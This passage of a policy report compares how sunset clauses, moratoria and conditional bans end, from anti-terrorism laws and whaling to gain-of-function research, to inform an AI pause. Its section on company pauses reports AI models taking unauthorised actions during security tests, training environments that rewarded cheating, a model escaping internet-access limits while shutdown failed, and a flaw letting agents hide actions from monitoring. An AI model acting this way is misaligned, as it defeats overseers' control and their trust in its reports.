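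British experience is similar. Under a 2011 law the home secretary can restrict the movements and contacts of terrorism suspects who have not been convicted. These powers were due to expire in December 2016. PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016) describes how the House of Commons approved another five years without a debate. The government needed only an order approved by both houses, not a new law. *Do Sunset Clauses Work* (2016) examined three British and two Australian anti-terrorism laws and concluded that their sunset clauses did not help parliaments hold governments to account. Anti-terrorism laws with sunset clauses are also a small and unusual group. In *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013) count only two Australian federal anti-terrorism laws that have ever had one.

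The American record is more mixed. About half of the new powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to end after 2005. Congress debated them intensely, extended them briefly, and made most of them permanent in March 2006. The renewal added privacy protections, as The Volokh Conspiracy notes. Congress kept expiry dates on a few of the most disputed powers, including one for collecting business records, and renewed those several times. They lapsed in March 2020, when the two houses and the president could not agree on terms.

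Berman argues that expiry dates rarely lead to a real reassessment of these laws because supporters of expiry dates make mistaken assumptions about how the world will have changed by then and underestimate the president's influence over security policy. The danger that justified the law is usually still there when it expires, and the officials who use the powers know the most about them. Legislators might also fear being blamed if they let a power lapse and an attack followed. Legislators voting on whether to end an AI pause would be in the same position if experts still disagreed about the risk.

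De Vries and Molloy are more hopeful in *From anti-terrorism legislation to COVID emergency laws*. They think sunset clauses may restore democratic accountability, but only if the reviews are high-quality and evidence-based.

### Restrictions on products and activities

Agencies and police powers have people inside government who want to keep them, unlike a ban on a technology. Restrictions on products and activities are a closer comparison for a pause on AI.

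In September 1994, the United States banned the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. Gersen cites a failed bill to make the ban permanent, and press reports that blamed National Rifle Association lobbying and election-year politics. In March 2004, a narrow majority of senators voted to extend the ban, but as an amendment to a bill that then failed, and the House never voted on an extension. The ban lapsed in September 2004 without opponents needing a majority to repeal it, and Congress has not restored it.

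The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped American states and cities from taxing internet access for three years. The ban hurt state and local governments that wanted the revenue, but it helped internet companies and everyone who paid for a connection. Few members of Congress wanted to be responsible for a new tax on their voters. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

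In November 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on the commercial growing of genetically modified crops, with research still allowed. Parliament has since extended it five times, most recently to the end of 2030, without making it permanent. Scientists in a government-funded national research programme reported in 2012 that they had found no harm to health or the environment from these crops, and only small economic gains for Swiss farmers. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway. Many consumers disliked the crops, and the main farmers' organisation, whose members the moratorium restricted, supported a policy that let them sell their food as free of genetic modification.

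Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium ended on time, but a permanent rule replaced it. Days after the Fukushima accident, Angela Merkel's government took the seven oldest reactors offline for three months and suspended its recent decision to let reactors run for longer. Government safety experts reported in May that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against floods and power failures. But an ethics commission advised Germany to give up nuclear power within ten years, and parliament voted in June to close every reactor in stages. The seven never restarted, and the country's last three reactors closed in April 2023. The short deadline probably did not cause the permanent closure. An earlier government had already legislated for a phase-out, most voters supported one, and the three months gave ministers time to write the law. When a restriction is the first step in a policy that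 many people already want, its end date is a poor guide to how long it will last.

The agreement on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean renews automatically, whereas a normal sunset clause ends a restriction unless someone renews it. Nine countries and the European Union signed the agreement in 2018, and it came into force in June 2021. They agreed not to allow commercial fishing in the high seas there until they know enough to manage it, and they set up a joint scientific programme to study the fish. The agreement lasts 16 years, until 2037, and then renews for five years at a time unless a member objects. Any single member can therefore end it then. The agreement has not yet been seriously tested, because nobody fished commercially in those waters before it began.

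### What separates the rules that lapse from the rules that stay

Whether a rule ends depends most on who loses from it. Gun owners and manufacturers knew what they had lost, cared a great deal and had a strong organisation. Suspected terrorists have few political allies, and Swiss farmers had little to gain from genetically modified crops. A pause on frontier AI would hurt a few very rich companies and their investors most, so on this evidence they would have a good chance of blocking a renewal. Far more people would miss out on better medicine, but they are much harder to organise because most of them don't know which treatments they would have had.

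How easy a restriction is to renew also matters. Britain's government needed only to get one order approved, whereas supporters of the assault weapons ban needed both houses and the president to accept a new law. Legislators who want a restriction to end by default should require a new law for each renewal, with a separate vote, and limit how long each extension can last. The Australian government could renew for ten years instead of the recommended five because nothing capped the length of a renewal. But these safeguards also make it easier for a determined minority to end a restriction that is still needed.

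Evidence has had less influence than the theory predicts. Swiss legislators extended their moratorium after a reassuring report, and German legislators closed reactors that their own experts considered relatively robust. Evidence seems to have mattered more in Texas, where the commission's staff turn their findings into a bill that legislators must accept, amend or reject, whereas a research programme alone does not require anyone to respond to its findings.

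A pause that legislators keep renewing can need a higher probability of catastrophe to justify it than a permanent ban does, if researchers learn nothing after the first term. Take the earlier example, in which a four-year pause costs 4, removes 10 percent of the risk and has a threshold of 3.6 percent. Suppose that each time the pause is due to end, there is a 75 percent chance of another four years. It will then last 16 years on average, at an average cost of 16. If researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk in every term, the pause removes 31 percent of the risk on average, and its threshold rises only to 4.7 percent. If they learn nothing after the first term, the pause still removes only 10 percent of the risk, and its threshold is 16/(0.1 × 1,100), or 14.5 percent. A permanent ban has a lower threshold, 9.1 percent, because it removes all of the risk.

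None of these cases gives a figure for that 75 percent or for q. They are not a random sample of temporary laws, because people write about laws that caused a fight or outlived their original purpose and rarely notice those that quietly end. Gersen mentions that early American states passed temporary riot acts, and all but Connecticut's expired after one to three years. According to Prospect, the US Sedition Act, which made some criticism of the government a crime, expired on 3 March 1801. Nobody has a complete list of such laws to compare with the Swiss moratorium or the Patriot Act. The Texas figures come from a full series of reviews, but they cover agencies, which have staff and budgets to defend, and a ban on a technology may have no such defenders.

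## Moratoria and conditional bans in other fields

Many of the best-known halts had no binding expiry date. They were meant to last until someone met a condition or an official body ended them, so how likely they are to persist depends on who can meet the condition and who judges the result. One explanation for why some ended and others did not is that a halt ends when the condition is technical, the people who want it lifted can produce the required evidence, and a standing body must rule on that evidence. On this view, a halt persists when the condition depends on someone else, or when people come to object to the activity on moral grounds.

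### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 the technique was easy enough for many laboratories to try. A group of scientists asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy asked Berg for help.

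The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that Berg met seven other scientists at MIT in April 1974 and that their open letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July. They asked researchers everywhere to hold off until an international conference had assessed the hazards and there were procedures for containing them. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the request covered only the experiments they thought most dangerous, namely those with animal tumour viruses and those that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested and no law required them to comply, but all of them did.

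About 150 scientists and a few lawyers met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could restart under precautions matched to its estimated danger, but that a few experiments should still wait. This ended a seven-month general halt. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, the conference led to the 1976 guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Laboratories had to follow them to keep their grants.

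Nobody at Asilomar knew how dangerous the experiments were. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who attended, later asked how anyone could have found out without experimenting and taking at least a small risk. The scientists avoided this problem by meeting the other half of the condition, containment. Some containment was physical, such as sealed rooms, and some was biological. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama spent more than a year breeding a strain of *E. coli* that could not survive outside a laboratory. Direct evidence about the danger came only after the halt. In 1979 NIH researchers reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH had already begun to relax its guidelines, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little or no special approval.

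Critics of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA have long complained, fairly, that the scientists who wanted to do the research also decided when it was safe to restart. The organisers kept biological warfare and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, so the conference dealt only with accidents, which better laboratories could prevent. That narrow agenda is probably also why the scientists could agree in a few days.

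People outside science were not necessarily harder to satisfy than scientists. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a panel of local residents, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides and recommended a few safeguards beyond those NIH required. The council let the work go ahead in February 1977.

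The halt seems to have done little harm. It delayed some kinds of experiment for seven months while other work continued. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the halt, and Genentech, the first big company to use it, opened in 1976. The rules that replaced the halt have lasted much longer. NIH still applies its guidelines in revised form, though in August 2026 it proposed replacing them with a policy for all biohazards (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). Fifty years of paperwork and inspections has been a burden, but a much smaller one than going without the technology for that long would have been.

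### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. The disputed kind makes a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually to learn how a pandemic might begin. In 2011 two groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that this led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research, which the researchers themselves called and ended.

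On 17 October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) attributes the pause to a series of accidents at government laboratories, including one in which staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention handled anthrax samples that might still have been live.

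The U.S. Government (2014) said the pause would last until a broad deliberation produced a new policy. An advisory board of scientists and security experts would weigh the risks and benefits, the National Academies would hold a conference, and officials would then write the policy. The government aimed to finish in under a year, allowing six months for the advice and three for the policy. An agency head could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

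The US pause on funding for certain gain-of-function research lasted 38 months, from October 2014 to December 2017. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity delivered its advice in May 2016, after 19 months, and officials took another 19 to act on it. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, issued a framework for reviewing risky proposals. NIH lifted the pause the same day in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025) reports that the pause affected 18 projects, 7 of which later received exemptions, and that no other department ever created its own review process.

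Because so few projects were involved, the direct loss was small, although nobody has measured what the other 11 might have found. A similar overrun would matter more for an AI pause, because a pause that continues after researchers stop learning can require a higher probability of catastrophe to be justified than a permanent ban does.

The 2014 pause ended with the adoption of a procedure for deciding about experiments, without anyone having to show that the experiments were safe. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that experts involved in the discussions welcomed the framework, though some said it left key questions open, such as how journals should publish the results. NIH continued to accept applications and sent the riskiest ones to the department for review before deciding whether to fund them.

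The procedure lost much of its credibility after Covid-19 appeared. Some people suspected that a laboratory accident had started the pandemic, and NIH had helped fund work on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH concluded that this project did not meet the criteria of either the 2014 pause or the 2017 framework. Critics replied that both should have covered it.

On 5 May 2025, the day before a stricter review policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It called for the suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until officials had written another policy, which they had 120 days to do. In July NIH announced that it was suspending 40 projects. Reason (2025) reports that even critics of gain-of-function research attacked the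 list, because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public. About half of the projects concerned tuberculosis, according to a Chinese article, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and did not end the halt. It prohibits federal funding for experiments with any of seven dangerous outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. A borderline project can get funding only if an independent review body finds that it falls outside the prohibition. Officials must review the policy at least every four years, but it has no end date or condition for lifting the prohibition. A suspension that was supposed to last about four months has therefore become an indefinite ban on federal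 funding for the core of this research.

The borderline projects are still listed as paused in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes with entries up to 16 November. By then, a tuberculosis researcher on the 2025 list had waited 16 months. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension ends once agencies have published guidance and set up the review body. NIH gives the deadline for the guidance as 120 days, which ran out on 17 November, although another passage gives departments 180 days. Researchers cannot shorten the wait, because only the government can write the guidance and appoint the reviewers.

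The objections now concern the scope of the rules as much as the delay. The article that Huxiu republished quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of this research. He is very unsure how officials will carry out the policy and thinks it could prove too loose or too strict. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather pay for safer facilities and training than risk prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease. Segal's proposal resembles the Asilomar solution, but it would not satisfy people who no longer trust the scientists and officials who run the laboratories.

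### California's nuclear law and its relatives

California bars new nuclear plants until there is a means of permanently disposing of high-level waste. The law began as a compromise. By the mid-1970s utilities were planning several more reactors in the state, and opponents had put Proposition 15, which would have restricted both existing and new plants, on the June 1976 ballot. Shortly before the vote, legislators passed milder laws that applied only to new plants, and voters then rejected the proposition by about two to one.

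The state energy commission judges whether the condition is met, which requires federal approval of a demonstrated technology for disposing of spent fuel. The commission reported in 1978 that no such technology existed. Finland has since built a deep repository for its spent fuel, but this doesn't count because the U.S. government must give the approval. A safer reactor design wouldn't help meet the condition either.

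The utilities therefore went to court instead of trying to meet the condition, arguing that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. In 1983 the US Supreme Court ruled for California because the state had an economic reason for the law. Nobody could say what storing the waste would cost. The law seemed to cause little loss at the time. It exempted plants already under way, including Diablo Canyon, which still supplies almost a tenth of the state's electricity. It did stop Sundesert, a plant that the San Diego utility was planning. But American utilities ordered no new reactors anywhere between 1979 and 2007, so for about thirty years the law mostly prohibited plants that nobody was trying to build. The loss has grown since, as the state has looked for electricity without carbon emissions.

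Other states copied the idea, and several have since given it up:

- Wisconsin repealed its law in 2016, after more than thirty years.
- Kentucky rewrote its 1984 law in 2017.
- Montana ended its restriction, which voters had approved in 1978, in 2021.
- West Virginia repealed its 1996 law in 2022.
- Illinois, which had barred new plants since 1987, allowed small reactors under a 2023 law and larger ones under a law signed in January 2026.

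Legislators in these states removed the condition because they wanted the electricity, the jobs or the option of replacing coal plants. Nobody had met it, and the federal government had still not opened a permanent repository. Kentucky's change is the most instructive because it replaced a requirement for permanent disposal, which only the federal government could provide, with a requirement for a safe storage plan, which the company that wants to build a plant can write.

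Some states have kept their restrictions on new nuclear plants. Oregon's 1980 law, which requires both a federal waste repository and a popular vote, was still in force in 2025, as was Minnesota's unconditional 1994 ban. In the states that changed course, the restrictions had lasted between 26 and 43 years, and repeal depended on a new political majority. A ban with a condition that nobody in the state can satisfy therefore works much like a permanent one, except that people may have voted for it because it looked temporary.

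### Commercial whaling

Twentieth-century whalers depleted one whale species after another, and by the 1960s blue whales were close to extinction. The International Whaling Commission, the body of governments that sets catch limits, had often allowed larger catches than its scientists advised. In 1972, a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year moratorium. On 23 July 1982, the commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season.

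Supporters presented the moratorium on commercial whaling as a pause to improve the science. The decision required the International Whaling Commission to keep the zero catch limits under review and, by 1990, to carry out a comprehensive assessment and consider other limits. It did not specify which findings would allow whaling to resume. Changing a catch limit takes a three-quarters majority, so just over a quarter of the voting members could keep the limits at zero.

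After 1990, the commission's scientists finished designing a procedure that sets a catch limit from estimates of current whale numbers and past catches. They tested it in computer simulations of a century of whaling to check that it protected whales even when the estimates were badly wrong. It allows no catch from a stock that has fallen below 54 percent of its original size. In 1993 the commission declined to adopt the procedure, and the chairman of its scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but would not use it until members had also agreed on a system of inspection. Those talks reached an impasse in 2006.

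By then many members no longer wanted to allow even a safe catch. Governments such as those of Australia and Britain opposed killing whales for profit at all, an objection that better evidence about whale numbers can't resolve. In 2018 Japan proposed a way to restart commercial whaling on healthy stocks and lost by 41 votes to 27. At the same meeting the commission declared that commercial whaling was no longer a necessary economic activity.

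The moratorium on commercial whaling is still in force, but the countries that lost most from it have found ways around it. Norway used its right to object and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission, rejoined with a reservation and resumed in 2006. Japan caught whales under permits for scientific research until the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic programme did not qualify. Japan left the commission in 2019 and now hunts commercially in its own waters. A treaty restriction that stays in place after serving its stated purpose may lose the members whose behaviour it was meant to change.

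The economic cost of the whaling moratorium has been small, because the industry was already shrinking and the most depleted species had protection before 1982. Waiting also destroys little of the benefit, because the whales that nobody catches can breed. A country that resumed hunting in 2030 would have lost several decades of catches but might find more whales. In the terms used for pauses, K stays low even though q has turned out to be high. This is unusual for a moratorium. When a medical treatment is delayed, for example, patients who die waiting never benefit from it.

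### Shorter cases

Four other subjects give five more halts, and most of these have had clearer endings.

| Halt | Trigger | What would end it, and who decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US restriction on silicone breast implants, 1992–2006 | Reports of ruptures and fears of autoimmune disease; makers lacked adequate safety data | Makers had to prove safety and effectiveness to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA approved two makers' implants in November 2006, after more than 14 years, and required ten-year follow-up studies. It later warned of a rare lymphoma linked to implants |
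| Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–2020 | Two crashes that killed 346 people | Boeing had to fix the flight-control software, and the Federal Aviation Administration had to approve the changes and new pilot training | US flights could resume after 20 months. Airlines in China waited until 2023. The halt cost Boeing about $20 billion. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX and led to a grounding of about three weeks |
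| US moratorium on deepwater drilling, 2010 | The Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed 11 workers, and the oil spill that followed | The interior secretary had to be satisfied about safety, with an outer limit of 30 November | A judge blocked the first version in June. The secretary issued another in July and lifted it early, on 12 October, but regulators issued no permit for the halted kind of drilling until 28 February 2011 |
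| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961 | Fear of radioactive fallout, and the start of talks on a test ban | No agreed condition. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each held back while the others did | The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and the United States two weeks later. A 1963 treaty banned tests above ground and under water |
| US nuclear test moratorium since 1992 | The end of the Cold War and a Soviet halt | Congress barred tests after September 1996 unless another country tested | India and Pakistan tested in 1998, but the United States did not resume. In October 2025 President Trump said that it would |

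### Why some conditions are met

Ten halts are too few to prove much, especially since the explanation at the start of this section comes from looking at cases like these. They also support some parts of the explanation better than others.

The most convincing lesson from these cases is that the people who want a halt lifted must be able to produce the evidence for lifting it. Boeing could rewrite its software, Berg's colleagues could breed weaker bacteria, and oil companies could build equipment to cap a blown-out deepwater well. The first drilling permit came soon after the oil companies had shown they could do this. California's utilities, by contrast, depended on federal action, as tuberculosis researchers do today. An AI company could test its own models, but it could not meet a condition that its foreign rivals also be under control.

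A standing body matters less than the explanation implies. California has an energy commission and the whaling commission meets regularly, yet both halts have persisted, while a one-off conference ended the recombinant DNA pause. The difference seems to be what the body must do when it receives evidence. A company that applies to the FDA gets an approval or a refusal. The FDA refused one implant maker in January 2004, against the advice of its own expert panel, but it gave reasons, and the company supplied more data and won approval in 2006. The whaling commission only had to "consider" other catch limits. It did so, and it could keep the limits at zero forever without breaking any rule.

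Meeting a technical condition is not enough to end a moratorium if the real objection lies elsewhere. The condition for resuming commercial whaling was highly technical, and scientists largely met it, but the moratorium continued. Switzerland similarly kept its moratorium on genetically modified crops after a research programme gave reassuring results, because many consumers didn't want the crops. Such objections may be hard to foresee. In 1982 some governments wanted better data and others already wanted whaling to end, and both could accept the same wording. People who would oppose superintelligence however safe it was could likewise vote for a halt "until it is safe" alongside people who mean the phrase literally.

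The restriction on silicone implants lasted more than 14 years, even though the makers could produce the evidence, an agency had to rule on it and the condition was technical. Companies had sold the implants for about three decades without running proper trials, and they then had to follow thousands of women for years to learn how often implants ruptured. In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine found no good evidence that implants caused the autoimmune diseases that had frightened people, but the restriction on most cosmetic use lasted another seven years. When the required evidence takes years to collect, a halt will be long even if everyone does what the condition requires.

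The 2014 pause in virus research ended even though the researchers could not write the policy on which it depended. The government had to write that policy, and officials wanted the research to continue because they thought it useful, which was why NIH had funded it. Depending on the government became much more dangerous for the researchers once an administration that distrusted the work took over. It is therefore hard to predict how long a halt will last when only the government can meet the condition for ending it, because elections can change whether the government wants to meet it.

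The nuclear test moratoria are the hardest to explain this way. The first ended because one party stopped cooperating, which no evidence could have prevented. The second continued even after India's tests in May 1998 met its legal condition for ending and the law no longer prohibited American tests. By then the weapons laboratories were learning to maintain the stockpile with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, so most of the people who might have demanded tests no longer needed them. A halt can thus outlast its condition because people have found a substitute for what it prohibits, in which case keeping it in place sacrifices much less than its length suggests.

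## AI restrictions that have already been lifted, lapsed or extended

Governments and companies have imposed many restrictions on AI and then had to decide whether to end them. Most restrictions on chatbots and frontier models ended within weeks, while those on facial recognition lasted for years. None was a months-long halt to training stronger models across the whole industry, so they are better evidence of how AI restrictions end than of what a long pause would do.

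### Blocks on chatbots

At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and didn't check users' ages. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Two weeks later the authority set conditions, most of them due by the end of April. OpenAI had to explain its use of data, let people object to it even if they had never used ChatGPT, and ask users to confirm their age. The company made these changes, and Italians got ChatGPT back on 28 April, after four weeks.

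Like Boeing, OpenAI could meet the conditions by changing its own product. Some requirements, including stronger age checks, had later deadlines, so people could use ChatGPT while OpenAI worked on them. The authority kept investigating and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. The company said it would appeal.

Listing conditions for lifting a restriction can end it quickly only if the company accepts the regulator's authority and will discuss the conditions. In January 2025 the Italian authority ordered a block on DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, after the companies behind it replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

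In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of others without their consent. All three had restored access by the start of February, after xAI introduced or promised new safeguards. Indonesia said it could block Grok again if the problem returned. The governments seem to have relied largely on xAI's assurances, so the quick restoration is weak evidence that Grok had become much safer.

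### American export controls

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before they supply certain goods or technology to foreigners. The United States has used them since October 2022 to limit China's access to advanced AI chips. The original limits had no end date, but officials dropped or reversed several later controls within months.

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. It also covered the weights of the strongest private models, the numbers that a model runs on. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department believed the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The rule was meant to be permanent, but the new administration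 disagreed with it and ended it before anyone could observe its effects.

The administration also reversed one of its own controls. In April 2025 it required Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to get a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia took a loss of $4.5 billion on the chips it could no longer sell. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to trade talks about Chinese rare-earth magnets. The chip had not changed, so any danger from selling it to China remained. Nvidia did not recover most of the lost sales, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

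In June 2026 the US president signed an executive order on reviewing AI models before release. The order made the review voluntary, allowed up to 30 days for it and expressly created no licensing requirement (HSF Kramer, 2026). Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

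The government feared that hostile users could get round the models' safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and the risks were no different from those of other models already on sale. In late June officials let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June they lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick credited two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. That standard is so vague that another company could hardly prepare to meet it.

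The controls lasted 18 days but led to a longer-lasting arrangement. Bove reports that Anthropic said it would give federal officials its frontier models to test before release, and would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating ways around safeguards. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a de facto licensing system whose rules the administration had not published, so outsiders could not be sure which models it covered.

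A review like this can cause little loss even if it is permanent. If every new model waits 30 days for approval, each arrives a month late, but the delays don't add up as long as developers work on the next model while they wait. In the running example, where the loss from a year's pause is 1, the loss from a month's delay is about 0.08. At a 5 percent probability of catastrophe, the review is worthwhile if it removes about 0.15 percent of the risk. A permanent review can therefore be justified at a lower probability of catastrophe than a temporary pause, because K depends on how long the benefits are delayed, not on how long the rule lasts. The loss would be larger if officials often took longer than 30 days, refused permission for reasons unrelated to safety, or left companies so unsure of the rules that they invested less.

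### Facial recognition

From January 2020, a California law with a three-year sunset clause prohibited police from using facial recognition on body camera footage. A bill to make the ban permanent failed in the state senate in 2022, and the law expired on 1 January 2023. Police departments could then use the technology unless their city had its own ban.

New York passed a moratorium on facial recognition and other biometric technology in schools in December 2020, after a district near Buffalo had started using it. The moratorium was to last until July 2022 or until the state's education commissioner approved the technology, whichever came later. According to a state study that the law required, published in August 2023, the risks of facial recognition in schools might outweigh the benefits, partly because the systems misidentify children, women and people of color more often. That September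 the commissioner banned facial recognition in schools, with no end date, and let districts decide for themselves about other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers.

This temporary restriction became permanent because of the evidence, which is how a conditional restriction is supposed to work. The formula for a pause that might never end assumes that the chance of persistence is independent of how dangerous the technology is. If a pause becomes a ban mainly when studies find serious danger, that chance is much less of a drawback, because the benefits people lose are mostly ones they would have been unwise to pursue.

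In June 2020, during protests about police violence, Amazon stopped selling its facial recognition software to police for one year. It said this might give Congress enough time to write rules. Congress didn't write any, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the pause until further notice. Amazon could extend its pause with a single announcement, whereas California legislators needed a new law to keep their ban.

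### Pauses inside AI companies

Companies can restrict their own work, and lift the restriction, faster than a government can. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because people might use it to mass-produce false or abusive text. It released larger and larger versions while watching for misuse, and published the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could gather evidence about misuse only because it had released the smaller versions.

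Anthropic's safety policy used to imply that the company would stop training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment in early 2026 because of what rivals were doing rather than because the safeguards were ready. PC Gamer gives the reason as the futility of stopping while everyone else continues.

Anthropic still chose to pause some of its work later that year. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a freeze in April on changes to the company's reinforcement learning environments, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The company was producing environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. The freeze lasted about a month. Staff found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments and fixed those before using them again.

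In the summer, after its models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic paused outside tests of unreleased models' hacking abilities. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a system to detect attempts to escape them. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or a better detector. Restarting in stages makes a pause less disruptive without giving up much protection, because safer work can resume before the most dangerous work.

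OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. The company had just had a serious security incident and had early evidence that an upcoming model might be critically dangerous at hacking. In a second pause, it held its largest planned training run until smaller runs gave it more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It also moved safety research to its new, more secure systems first, which was a good choice if Gan is right that a pause lowers the risk most when safety research gets the computing power. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring, which continues after the pause, uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

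These safeguards didn't prevent another incident. On 20 September a research model got past the limits on its internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and training continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it said it would keep the pause in place until it had confirmed the fix and tried further attacks on its own system.

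Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI's teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found several previously unknown flaws. The company fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. It abandoned the run in which the incident happened and planned a new one. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to release. They include a way to stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

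Engineers could meet the condition for ending the September pause in days, but OpenAI alone decided whether they had met it. Reuters reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before training resumed, argues that companies should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation would at least give outside reviewers something to check.

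Both companies also carried on with other work, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that "neither is stopping". In Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler calls the pauses a good first step but wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thinks the companies still lack serious preventative controls. The September incident, a month after OpenAI announced its new safeguards, supports this view.

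### How the restrictions ended

| Restriction | What was supposed to end it | Duration | How it ended | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI's judgment about misuse | 9 months | OpenAI released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse | Nothing formal |
| California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras, 2020 | A date | 3 years | It expired | Bans in some cities |
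| Amazon's pause on facial recognition sales to police, 2020 | A date, one year away | Indefinite | Amazon extended it until further notice | The pause itself |
| New York's moratorium on biometric technology in schools, 2020 | The commissioner's approval, after a study | 33 months | The commissioner banned facial recognition | A ban with no end date |
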